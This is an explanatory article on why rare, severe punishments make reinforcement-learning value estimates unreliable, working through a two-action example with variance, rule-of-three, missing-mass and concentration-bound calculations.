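# Rare punishments and high-variance rewards in reinforcement learning: what training samples can and cannot teach

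## Reward, expected value and variance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually favours the actions that have earned more reward. This works well when a few tries show roughly what an action is worth, but much less well when an action usually brings a small gain and, very rarely, a very large loss. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, give the example of a car speeding on a highway. Higher speed earns a higher reward because the car arrives sooner, but on a slippery road it may in rare cases end in catastrophe.

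A rare punishment is a large negative reward that follows an action with small probability. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, study catastrophic risk, which has very low frequency and very high severity. They attribute the difficulty of handling it to the scarcity of observations of the worst outcomes, and they apply their method to hedging financial options. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, give the examples of a failed computer network link, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over and sudden market turmoil. In their model, these events occur with the same probability whatever the agent does. The speeding driver, however, can reduce the risk by slowing down. When the agent can avoid the punishment by choosing another action, its success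 depends on learning what each action is worth.

### Agents, policies and value estimates

The agent is the program that learns and chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy. In the opening chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which can be as simple as a lookup table. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and it often gives each action a probability instead of selecting a single action.

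An episode is one run of a task from start to end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is one sampled answer, which they also call a rollout.

The standard goal for an agent is to maximise the expected value of the sum of the rewards it receives. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed this way. The expected reward of an action is the average reward over all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Most training methods are designed to maximise expected reward summed over the episode.

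The agent never observes the expected reward directly, however. It receives one reward at a time and must estimate the average from these samples. A value estimate is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward from a state or an action. Value differs from immediate reward because a state that gives little reward now may lead to states that give a lot. *Introduction* notes that values are much harder to determine than rewards. On a task with chance in it, the agent must try each action many times before the estimate becomes reliable. The number of tries needed depends on how much the reward varies from one try to the next.

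### A safe action and a risky action

Take an agent that makes one decision per episode, between two actions. The safe action always pays 0. The risky action pays +1 every time, but with probability 0.001 it also costs 2,000. Nothing follows the decision, so the value of each action is simply its expected reward. For the safe action that is 0. For the risky action it is

1 − (0.001 × 2,000) = 1 − 2 = −1.

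The safe action is therefore better by 1 per try on average, but only because of one rare outcome. In 999 tries out of 1,000, on average, the risky action earns 1 more than the safe action, and in the remaining try it earns 1,999 less. Someone watching the two side by side would therefore think the risky action was better, and a learner that counted wins would keep choosing it however much data it had.

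The variance measures how far the rewards scatter. It is the average squared distance of a reward from its expected value. In the usual case the risky action pays +1, which lies 2 above the mean of −1. In the punished case it pays 1 − 2,000 = −1,999, which lies 1,998 below the mean. Hence

variance = (0.999 × 2²) + (0.001 × 1,998²) ≈ 4 + 3,992 = 3,996.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 63. It has the same units as the reward, so we can compare it with the difference between the two actions' mean rewards, which is only 1. The punishment accounts for 3,992 of the variance of 3,996, or 99.9 per cent. The safe action's reward has zero variance, so one try is enough to learn its mean.

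A rare event causes this trouble only if it also has a large effect on value. Frank and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a rare event, which must substantially change the value of at least one state. The punishment in the example meets the condition because the risky action would be worth +1 without it and is worth −1 with it. The action would break even if the probability of punishment were 0.0005, or one in 2,000 tries. To rank the two actions correctly, an agent therefore has to distinguish an event that happens once in 1,000 tries from one that happens less than once in 2,000.

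The size of the penalty matters too. If it were 500 instead of 2,000, the risky action would have an expected reward of +0.5, and an agent that maximised expected reward ought to take it. Some people would still object, but they would be objecting to the goal. The cliff task in *Replay For Safety* (2021) is of this kind. Reaching the goal pays 10, falling off the cliff costs 12, and the route with the highest expected reward runs as close as possible to the edge. Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value estimate for each action in each state, duly learned the dangerous route. The paper's own method learned a safer one at the price of a slightly lower expected reward. (The randomness also enters at a different place. A fall always costs the same 12, and chance decides which state the agent lands in. In the two-action example chance acts on the reward itself.)

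Baumann and Noorani (2023) extend the objection to this goal in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. An expected value averages over infinitely many imagined runs, so a few runs with very high rewards can dominate it even when almost every run ends badly. For example, if an agent repeatedly bets its whole stake with equal chances of tripling or losing it, the expected stake after 20 rounds is more than 3,000 times the original, but the chance of having anything left is about one in a million.

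This is a serious objection, but the two-action example does not depend on it. In that example, the safe action already has the higher expected reward, so an agent with the conventional goal of maximising expected reward should avoid the punishment. If it does not, its estimate of the expected reward is wrong.

### The sample average and its error

The obvious way to estimate an expected reward is to try the action n times, add up the rewards and divide by n. This is the sample average. As n grows without limit it converges on the expected reward, for the risky action as for any other. The practical matter is how wrong it is likely to be at a given n, and the usual measure of that is the standard error, the typical error of a sample average:

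standard error = standard deviation / √n.

The square root comes from how independent errors combine. If the reward from each try has variance σ² and no try influences another, the variances add, so the sum of n rewards has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. This standard deviation grows more slowly than n because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The average is the sum divided by n, so its standard deviation is σ/√n. Taking four times as many tries halves this, and taking a hundred times as many reduces it to a tenth.

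*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes an old test of minted coins, in which inspectors compared a sample of, say, 100 coins with a standard. In 1150, they set the permitted deviation at 1/400. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre did not show until 1730 that the scatter in a sample's total weight grows with the square root of the sample size. If the coins vary independently, the total weight of 100 coins scatters ten times as much as the weight of one coin, not a hundred times as much, as simple proportion would suggest. Wainer calls this formula the most dangerous equation because ignorance of it has done so much harm.

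For the risky action, the standard error is about 6.3 after 100 tries, 2 after 1,000 and 0.63 after 10,000. The agent has to detect a difference of 1 between the actions. After 1,000 tries, which produce one punishment on average, the standard error is still twice that difference.

After 1,000 tries, the sample average is +1 if the agent has met no punishment, −1 if it has met one, −3 if it has met two, and 2 lower for each further punishment. An agent that meets none, which has a probability of about 37 per cent, wrongly ranks the risky action above the safe one. An agent that meets three ranks them correctly but greatly underestimates the value of the risky action.

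*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) explains why ordinary experience with machine learning is a poor guide here. Many common tasks keep every reward between 0 and 1 and fix the episode length, which makes random sampling fairly efficient. A reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The risky action's standard deviation is more than 120 times that limit. Because standard error falls with the square root of the number of tries, the risky action needs roughly 16,000 times as many tries to reach the same standard error.

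The formula requires the true standard deviation, which the learner does not know, so in practice one uses the standard deviation of the rewards observed so far. The calculated standard error is then misleading when the sample contains no punishments, which is when a check on the estimate is most needed. Suppose that 1,000 tries have brought no punishment. Every reward is +1, so the observed standard deviation and the calculated standard error are both 0, even though the estimate is wrong by 2. One punishment in the same 1,000 tries would have raised the calculated standard error to 2, which is about right.

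NS and colleagues found the same effect in simulated data. They added up the rewards of 50 steps, with a fixed penalty for each failed step, and repeated this 10,000 times for failure probabilities of 5, 1 and 0.5 per cent per step. Every sample was correct, but as failures became rarer, more of the totals fell at the most common value and fewer samples showed the bad outcomes that mattered.

### Sparse, delayed and mismeasured rewards

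Rewards can be hard to learn from for other reasons, and three of these are easy to confuse with high variance.

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, and success is hard to reach. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty soda cans and receives +1 for each can and otherwise mostly 0. If the only can in the building is behind several closed doors, the robot may wander for a long time with nothing to learn from. A sparse reward need not involve chance. If the right sequence of moves always leads to the can, one success is enough to learn what that sequence is worth, and the hard part is finding it. The risky action needs no such search because it produces rewards from the first try.

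*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) is a likely source of the confusion, since it names sparsity as a major cause of variance. But it uses "variance" to mean the spread in performance between repeated training runs of the same algorithm, not the variance of one action's reward. In its sparse tasks, an agent might observe no reward for 100 episodes. Making the value estimates less pessimistic was one of the fixes that helped. The same change would move the risky action's estimate in the wrong direction, because that estimate is too optimistic until the first punishment arrives.

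A delayed reward comes long after the action that earned it. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A blunder on move 12 may lead to a loss on move 50, and the agent has to work out which of its moves caused it. If the opponent always replied in the same way, the same moves would always lead to the same result, so the reward would have no variance but would still be delayed. In the two-action example, the reward has variance but no delay. The punishment comes immediately, so it is clear which action caused it.

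A mismeasured reward does not match what the designer wants. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. More data would not help and might make the problem worse, because the agent would get better at the wrong task. With a rare punishment, the rewards are correct, and enough samples would lead the agent to the right choice.

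These last two cases can look identical in a training log. If a designer records the +1 for the risky action but forgets to record the penalty of 2,000, the log shows +1 after every try. A correct log looks the same until the first punishment occurs. Further tries will eventually correct the estimate only if the penalty is recorded when it occurs.

Real tasks can mix all of these. A rare punishment may also arrive late, or the designer may set it too low. When the reward is immediate, frequent and correctly measured, as in the two-action example, the remaining questions are whether the punishment occurs in training at all and, if it does, how close the average of the sampled rewards comes to −1.

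## The probability that a punishment never occurs in training

The chance that a punishment never occurs in training follows from one multiplication. If an action brings a punishment with probability p, a single try passes without one with probability 1 − p. When the tries are independent these probabilities multiply, so the chance of no punishment in n tries is

(1 − p)^n.

For small p there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so the logarithm of the whole expression is close to −np, and

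(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

For the risky action, with p = 0.001, the chance of no punishment is about 90 per cent in 100 tries, 37 per cent in 1,000 and 5 per cent in 3,000. For 1,000 tries, the exact figure is 36.77 per cent and the approximation gives 36.79 per cent.

The exponent np is the expected count, the average number of punishments in n tries. A punishment with a probability of one in a million fails to occur in a million tries as often as the example's punishment fails to occur in 1,000. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026), a paper on optimisation under extreme risks, observes that simple sampling of a very rare event will more likely than not produce no events, and so an estimated probability of 0. This is true when the expected count is below about 0.69. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses the same formula but wrongly puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p experiments at more than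 50 per cent, when it is e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent.

To meet the punishment at least once with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs enough tries to bring the chance of none down to δ. Setting e^(−np) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / p.

An agent that tries the risky action 693 times has an even chance of being punished at least once. The chance rises to 95 per cent after about 3,000 tries and 99 per cent after about 4,600. Each try is independent, so an agent that has gone unpunished for 3,000 tries has the same 37 per cent chance of avoiding punishment in the next 1,000 as it had in the first 1,000.

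These calculations assume that the tries are independent. If one day in 1,000 is icy, and the punishment follows every try on icy days and never occurs on other days, its long-run rate is still 0.001 per try. But 1,000 tries spread over ten days will miss it with probability 0.999^10, or about 99 per cent, because the agent has in effect sampled only ten days.

### The rule of three

In practice nobody knows p, so we have to infer which rates could plausibly have produced a clean record, meaning n tries without a punishment. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, looks for the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives np ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, so the rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, n tries would produce at least one punishment more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch,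 Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

After 1,000 tries of the risky action without a punishment, punishment rates up to 0.003 remain plausible. That range includes both the true rate of 0.001 and the break-even rate of 0.0005, so these tries are not enough to tell which action is better. Lowering the upper limit to the break-even rate takes 6,000 tries without a punishment. At the true rate, only about one training run in 400 would get that far.

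The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the stakes rise. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company therefore needs a crash rate below one in 100 million miles, and according to the paper, testing for this would take at least 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million miles without a crash.

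The figure 3/n is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can mislead. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a screening test for rare metabolic disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negative results when the newborn daughter of one of the three researchers tested positive. Setting the test's false-positive rate at the upper limit of 3/13,000, supposedly the cautious choice, gave a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder. The danger looked smaller than it did with their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, which gave a 5.3 per cent chance.

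### Which tries count

The n in these formulas counts tries of the risky action in the kind of situation where the punishment can follow. The total number of training steps may be far larger. In a task with one decision per episode, the expected count of punishments is

number of episodes × share of episodes with that situation × probability that the agent takes the action there × p.

If a situation arises in 1 per cent of a million training episodes, and the agent then takes the risky action 1 per cent of the time, it takes that action about 100 times. If each try has a one in 1,000 chance of being punished, the expected number of punishments is 0.1, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that the run contains none. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients.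 If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the upper limit on its rate is one in 1,000, but if only 60 of them were over 80 years old, the limit for that age group is 5 per cent.

The environment determines how often the situation arises, and the policy, which changes during training, determines how often the agent takes the action. An agent that comes to favour the risky action takes it more often and is punished sooner, so the mistake tends to correct itself while training continues. This correction does not happen for an action that the agent rarely takes in training but often takes afterwards. If the action is punished once in 1,000 tries on average, an agent that tries it 100 times in training and a million times in use will probably finish training without being punished and then incur about 1,000 punishments.

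In *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) studied how an agent's skill is affected when some situations occur far more often than others. They built three simulated worlds at DeepMind, named after Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. In one world, a playroom, the agent saw three objects from a set of 50 and was told to lift one of them. It received a reward of 1 for lifting the right object and 0 for lifting a wrong one. In training, the chance of drawing an object was inversely proportional to the cube of its rank, so the most common object was 125,000 times as likely to be drawn as the rarest.

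Most of the agents scored at least 97 per cent when objects appeared as often as in training. But agents trained with IMPALA, a policy-gradient algorithm, succeeded only 59 per cent of the time with the ten rarest objects. Choosing at random would have succeeded 33 per cent of the time. In another world, a two-dimensional grid with 20 fixed maps, success fell from 85 per cent in training to 24 per cent for the rarest objects on the rarest maps. The training score barely reflected this weakness because rare situations contribute little to an average.

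The agent may have seen too few examples of the rare objects because of the environment or because of its own choices. To separate these causes, Chan and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier, which has no influence over its data, on the same skewed mixture of objects. In a simpler task of finding the named object, the classifier was right on 64 per cent of the rare objects and the reinforcement-learning agent on 66 per cent. Scarcity in the environment therefore seems enough to explain the loss of accuracy on rare objects.

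The third world, which had 30 tasks and a milder skew, gave a less clear result. The IMPALA agent reached 0.55 of the human score when tasks were weighted by their training frequencies, 0.31 when all tasks were weighted equally, and 0.32 on the six rarest, so it did no worse on the rare tasks than on the average task. Chan and colleagues ran only three training runs per condition and caution against reading much into the differences between algorithms. Their agents were also small by present standards. Some changes to training helped. Success in lifting rare objects rose from 59 to 66 per cent when the agent also had to reconstruct what it saw and read.

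None of these worlds contained a severe punishment. If an action in an already rare situation led to one with probability 0.001, the punishment would occur at most one-thousandth as often as the situation.

### Two worlds with the same data

A clean record limits what any learner can do, whatever its algorithm. Imagine a punishing world, which is the two-action example as it stands, and a harmless world, which is the same except that the punishment never occurs. The safe action is the right choice in the punishing world and the risky action is the right choice in the harmless one. The argument has three premises:

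1. Until a punishment occurs, the agent's observations follow the same probabilities in both worlds.
2. In the punishing world, n tries bring no punishment with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. The learner's choices depend only on those observations and on its own random numbers.

A learner that was never punished in training therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its behaviour is wrong in one of them.

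The size of the error is easy to work out here, because a wrong choice costs 1 per decision on average in either world. Let r be the probability that the learner takes the risky action after a clean record. In the harmless world it loses 1 − r per decision. In the punishing world it loses r after a clean record, and even if it always chooses correctly once it has met a punishment, its average loss over all training runs is r(1 − p)^n. Lowering r reduces one loss and raises the other. The best compromise makes them equal, at

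loss = (1 − p)^n / (1 + (1 − p)^n).

The bound is 0.27 per decision after 1,000 tries and 0.05 after 3,000. No learner that satisfies the premises can do better than this in both worlds, even with a larger network or more computation on the same data.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* tested 50 versions of a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. One such agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes after about 300,000 episodes of training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 versions had not fallen once. Their failure rates differed, but the tests had not revealed this, so the experimenters could only pick among the 36 at random. A more efficient testing method found a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen this way.

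The argument's premise of identical observations is false whenever the danger gives warning signs. A car, for example, usually skids many times before it crashes. If skids occur in 2 per cent of tries in the punishing world and never in the harmless one, the chance of 1,000 tries in the punishing world without a skid is about e^(−20), or two in a billion. The two worlds therefore look different long before the first crash. The learner still has to connect skidding with crashing, however, and an agent that learns only from rewards will not do so if skids carry no penalty.

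The probability in the second premise is correct only if the tries are independent and each has the same chance of punishment. If punishments cluster, as on the icy days, a record without any is more likely and the argument is stronger. If the punishment results from wear, and a part always breaks by its thousandth use, a record of more than 1,000 tries without punishment is impossible and the argument does not apply.

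The third premise, that the learner relies on these data alone, is the hardest to satisfy, because any rule for turning a clean record into a decision contains an assumption about how common punishments are. Bayesian statistics makes that assumption explicit as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before the data arrive. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, whereas the old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the new agent's reaction rate, which is twelve times the old rate. With a prior centred on the old rate, the corresponding limit is 0.11 per cent.

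Winkler and colleagues also found that standard priors meant to express ignorance give very different estimates when no events have been observed. In the two-action example, this difference can reverse the decision. Suppose a learner knows that a punishment would reduce its reward by 2,000 but not how likely it is, and has tried the risky action 1,500 times without being punished. If it began by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it now estimates the rate at 1 in 1,502. That is above the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000, so it chooses the safe action. If it began with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, its estimate is about 1 in 3,000 and it chooses the risky action.

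A learner with a prior of this sort still behaves the same way in both worlds. The prior only determines in which world that behavior is wrong, and a good prior makes it the less likely one. Information about the actual world helps more because it can lead the learner to behave differently in each. The accident figures for a road, for example, would differ between the punishing world and the harmless one, so the argument no longer applies to a driver who has read them.

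An agent that generalises across similar actions can also learn about one of them from a punishment that followed another. If 20 similar actions carry the same risk and an agent tries each of them 150 times, the chance of no punishment is 86 per cent for any one action but only 5 per cent for all 20 together. Neural networks do generalise in this way to some extent. In a harder playroom task, Chan and colleagues had agents put a named object into one of two boxes. The agents learned to lift all 50 objects but practised putting only the ten most common into boxes. With the ten rarest they still succeeded 49 per cent of the time, well above the 17 per cent expected from choosing an object and box at random but far below their training score of at least 97 per cent. Generalisation can also do harm, because many harmless actions that resemble a dangerous one will raise the agent's estimate of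 the dangerous action's value.

### Unseen probability mass

Real tasks may contain many rare punishments, each with its own cause. An agent may be almost certain to miss some of them even if it is unlikely to miss any particular one. Suppose there are 100 risky actions, each with its own punishment of probability 0.001, and the agent tries each action 3,000 times. It has a 5 per cent chance of missing any given punishment, so it misses five on average. The chance that it encounters all 100 is about 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of encountering them all, it needs to try each action about ln(100/0.05)/0.001, or 7,600, times, for a total of 760,000 tries.

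That calculation requires a list of the possible punishments, which designers seldom have. In a medical example from Painsky, New Zealand's health ministry counted 58 new cancer cases among Māori women under 30 in 2006. The cases covered 37 of the 75 types of cancer in the ministry's study. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 38 types could not occur in that population.

The unseen probability mass, or missing mass, is the total probability of all the outcomes that have not yet occurred. Its expected value after n tries is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability and (1 − p)^n is the chance that it has not yet appeared. If the example's punishment probability of 0.001 were spread over 100 different kinds of accident, each with probability 0.00001, then 10,000 tries would produce ten accidents on average. About 90 of the 100 kinds would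 still be unseen, and together they would hold 0.0009 of the original 0.001. The unseen kinds matter when the agent has to learn a separate precaution against each one, but not when it only needs the average reward of a single action, because every accident counts towards that average.

While working to break the German Enigma cipher, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the unseen mass without a list. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds of outcome that have occurred exactly once, divided by n. An outcome with probability p occurs exactly once in n tries with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding up over all outcomes gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). This is exactly the expected unseen mass after n − 1 tries rather than n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof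 that the resulting bias is never more than 1/n.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies the estimate only to "interesting" outcomes, and it can be restricted to punishments in the same way. Suppose that 10,000 episodes contain twelve punishments of ten kinds, eight of which occurred once and two twice. The estimated unseen mass is 8/10,000, so about one future episode in 1,250 should contain a new kind of punishment. The error formula of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a typical error of roughly 0.00035 here, so the estimate is rough but useful.

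The estimate is useless when the record contains no punishments, because no kind of punishment has occurred exactly once and the estimate is therefore 0 in both the harmless world and the punishing world. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports more generally that, without some assumption about the distribution, no estimator of the unseen mass is consistent in every case. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the unseen punishments are. An unseen mass of 0.0008 lowers the expected reward per episode by 1.6 if each new punishment subtracts 2,000, and by 16 if each subtracts 20,000.

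## How many samples an accurate estimate needs

An agent that tries the risky action 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the punishment at least once, but its estimate of the action's value may still be poor. The expected number of punishments is three, but two are just as likely, and one punishment more or fewer changes the average reward by 0.67. The agent has to meet the punishment many times to get an accurate average, because only then is the chance variation in the count small compared with the count.

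The number of tries follows from the variance. Let the penalty be L and its probability p. In one try the agent pays either L or nothing, so the mean payment is pL and the mean of its square is pL². The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

variance = pL² − (pL)² = p(1 − p)L².

The +1 that the risky action always pays adds nothing, because it never varies. Setting the standard error equal to a target ε and solving for n gives

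n = p(1 − p)L² / ε².

For the risky action the variance is 3,996, as before. Reducing the standard error to 0.5, half the difference between the two actions, takes about 16,000 tries, and reducing it to 0.25 takes about 64,000.

### Rarer and larger penalties

Suppose a designer makes the penalty ten times rarer and ten times larger. The expected penalty c = pL stays at 2, and the risky action is still worth −1. Since p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the formula becomes

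n ≈ cL / ε².

The number of tries therefore grows in proportion to L. Each action in the following table has an expected reward of −1.

| Probability p | Penalty L | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one punishment | Tries for a standard error of 0.5 | Expected punishments in those tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 29 | 144 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 299 | 1,584 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 16,000 | 16 |
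| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 160,000 | 16 |
| 0.00001 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 1.6 million | 16 |

The agent needs about 16 punishments in nearly every row, and each takes ten times as long to occur as in the row above. An accurate estimate takes about five times as many tries as encountering a single punishment.

The figure of 16 comes from the relative error, which is the standard error as a fraction of the quantity being estimated. Dividing the standard error by the expected penalty pL cancels L. For a relative error r, the agent needs

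n = (1 − p) / (p r²) ≈ 1 / (p r²),

or about 1/r² punishments. An error of 0.5 in an expected penalty of 2 is a relative error of 0.25, hence 16 punishments. A relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 punishments, or 100,000 tries of the risky action.

An estimate of a rare probability can have a small absolute error but a large relative error. If the true probability of punishment is 0.001, ten tries are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01. But an error of that size is ten times the true probability, and it changes the expected penalty by 20. An estimate of 0 has an absolute error of only 0.001 but a relative error of 100 per cent. Lam and Meesena therefore use relative error to judge estimates of rare probabilities.

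Choosing correctly can take far fewer tries than estimating accurately. If the penalty were 20,000 and its probability still 0.001, the variance would be 100 times as large, and a standard error of 0.5 would take 1.6 million tries. But the risky action would be worth −19, and a single punishment in the first 20,000 tries would be enough to show that it was worse. Choosing is hard when the expected penalty is of the same order as the usual gain, as in the running example.

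*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* found that random testing of its simulated humanoid needed about 510,000 episodes to estimate the rate of falls to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence. Training had taken fewer than 300,000. The test figure is close to the theoretical one. Meeting this standard takes enough episodes to expect about 4.7 rare events, or about 520,000 episodes for an agent that falls once in 110,000.

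### Chebyshev, Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

A standard error describes the typical error of a sample average but does not by itself limit how often larger errors occur. A concentration bound gives an upper limit on the probability that the average lies more than a distance t from the true mean. Three such bounds are in common use. All of them assume independent tries, but each requires different knowledge about the rewards. In the calculations below, the average must lie within t = 0.5 of the true value of −1, with a probability of failure of at most δ = 0.05.

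Chebyshev's inequality requires only that the variance σ² is finite, which is not true of every kind of penalty. It limits the probability of a larger miss to σ²/(nt²), so a sufficient number of tries is

n = σ² / (t²δ) = 3,996 / (0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 320,000.

Lam and Meesena make the same argument in relative terms, requiring the estimated probability to lie within rp of p. They obtain a sample size of σ²/(r²p²δ), where σ² is now p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. With r = 0.25 this again gives 320,000. The sample size still grows as 1/p, and requiring 95 per cent confidence multiplies it by 20.

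Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range. If every reward lies in an interval of width R, a sufficient number is

n = R² ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

The risky action's rewards lie between −1,999 and +1, so R is 2,000 and n is about 29.5 million.

Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range. In the form that Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, apply, and with both directions of error allowed for, the miss is with probability at least 1 − δ no larger than

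√(2σ² ln(2/δ) / n) + 2R ln(2/δ) / (3n).

Setting this to 0.5 gives about 137,000 tries. At that point the variance term contributes 0.46 and the range term only 0.04, because the range term shrinks as 1/n and the variance term only as 1/√n.

| Method | What one must know | Tries for 95% confidence | Tries for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | Variance | 320,000 | 16 million |
| Hoeffding | Range | 29.5 million | 61 million |
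| Bernstein | Variance and range | 137,000 | 282,000 |
| Normal approximation | Variance, and that n is large enough | 61,000 | 173,000 |

The normal approximation treats the sample average as if it followed a bell curve. It is nearly right at 61,000 tries, although it is not a guarantee. With that many tries, the expected count is 61, and the true probability that the sample average lands within 0.5 of the true mean is about 94 per cent.

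Hoeffding's figure is more than 200 times Bernstein's because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, not how often the extremes occur. It has to hold for every distribution within that range, including one that gives −1,999 half the time and +1 the other half. That distribution has a variance of R²/4, or one million, while the risky action's variance is 3,996, smaller by a factor of 250. In general the factor is 1/(4p(1 − p)), so Hoeffding's inequality becomes looser as the punishment becomes rarer.

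*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* applies Hoeffding's inequality to the car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million faultless miles. It concludes that reaching a fixed absolute error would take 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if the penalty for a crash were no larger than what ordinary driving could gain or lose. The factor is this large because Hoeffding's bound grows with the square of the range. At the company's break-even crash rate of one in 100 million, the variance is only about 10⁸, and Bernstein's inequality brings the factor down to roughly 400 million, which is 25 million times smaller but still hopeless for a test fleet.

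Bernstein's inequality, however, depends on the variance, which is p(1 − p)L². Anyone who knows the variance and L already knows p, except for which of the two outcomes is the rare one. A learner that knows only the range cannot rule out frequent punishments before it has data, so it needs to plan for the larger number of samples given by Hoeffding's inequality. Once it has data, it can use an empirical Bernstein inequality, which replaces the true variance with the sample variance and compensates with a larger range term.

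After 1,000 tries without a punishment, the calculated standard error is 0, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is exact. The usual empirical Bernstein bound corrects this with a range term, which is still about 17, so the bound allows an expected reward as low as −16. The rule of three allows −5, because it uses the fact that there is only one possible penalty. Both bounds show that 1,000 tries without a punishment don't rule out a negative expected reward, but calculating them requires knowing how large a punishment could be.

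### How often the risky action still looks profitable

For a choice between two actions, getting the sign of the estimate right matters most. The risky action looks profitable after n tries if the agent has received fewer than n/2,000 punishments. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of this, and the table compares it with the normal approximation.

| Tries | Expected punishments | Runs with an average above 0 | Runs with an average of exactly 0 | Normal approximation for an average above 0 |
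|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | none | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | none | 31% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 14% | 27% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 9% | 15% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Using round numbers of tries makes the agent look somewhat more reliable than it is. After 4,000 tries, two punishments bring the average to exactly 0, which counts as a tie. One more try without a punishment makes the average positive, and the share of runs that favour the risky action rises from 9 to 24 per cent. At 2,000 tries, the rise is from 14 to 41 per cent. More data can therefore make the ranking less reliable for a while. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* similarly found in experiments that adding episodes did not steadily improve the estimated failure rate when the number of episodes was of the order of 1/p.

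The normal approximation fails in the upper rows because a bell curve is symmetrical and the distribution of these averages is not. With 500 tries, about 61 per cent of training runs contain no punishment and give an estimate of +1 for the action's value. Another 30 per cent contain one punishment and give −3, and the remaining 9 per cent give −7 or lower. The sample average is unbiased, since the mean of all these estimates is the true value, −1. But most runs give an estimate that is too high and a minority give one that is far too low, so someone who trains only one agent will most likely overestimate the action's value.

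The lopsidedness fades as punishments accumulate. At 16,000 tries, 47 per cent of runs overestimate the action's value, 43 per cent underestimate it, and the rest estimate it exactly.

Error bars are also unreliable when the sample contains few punishments. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either side of the sample average. After 1,000 tries of the risky action, this interval contains the true value in only 63 per cent of runs, and nearly all the failures are runs without a punishment. Coverage rises to about 91 per cent after 4,000 tries and 94 per cent after 16,000. The number of punishments seen so far is therefore a better guide than the number of tries to whether the error bars are reliable.

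### Many states and long horizons

Most tasks involve a sequence of decisions, so the agent has to estimate total future reward instead of a single reward. The theory usually gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

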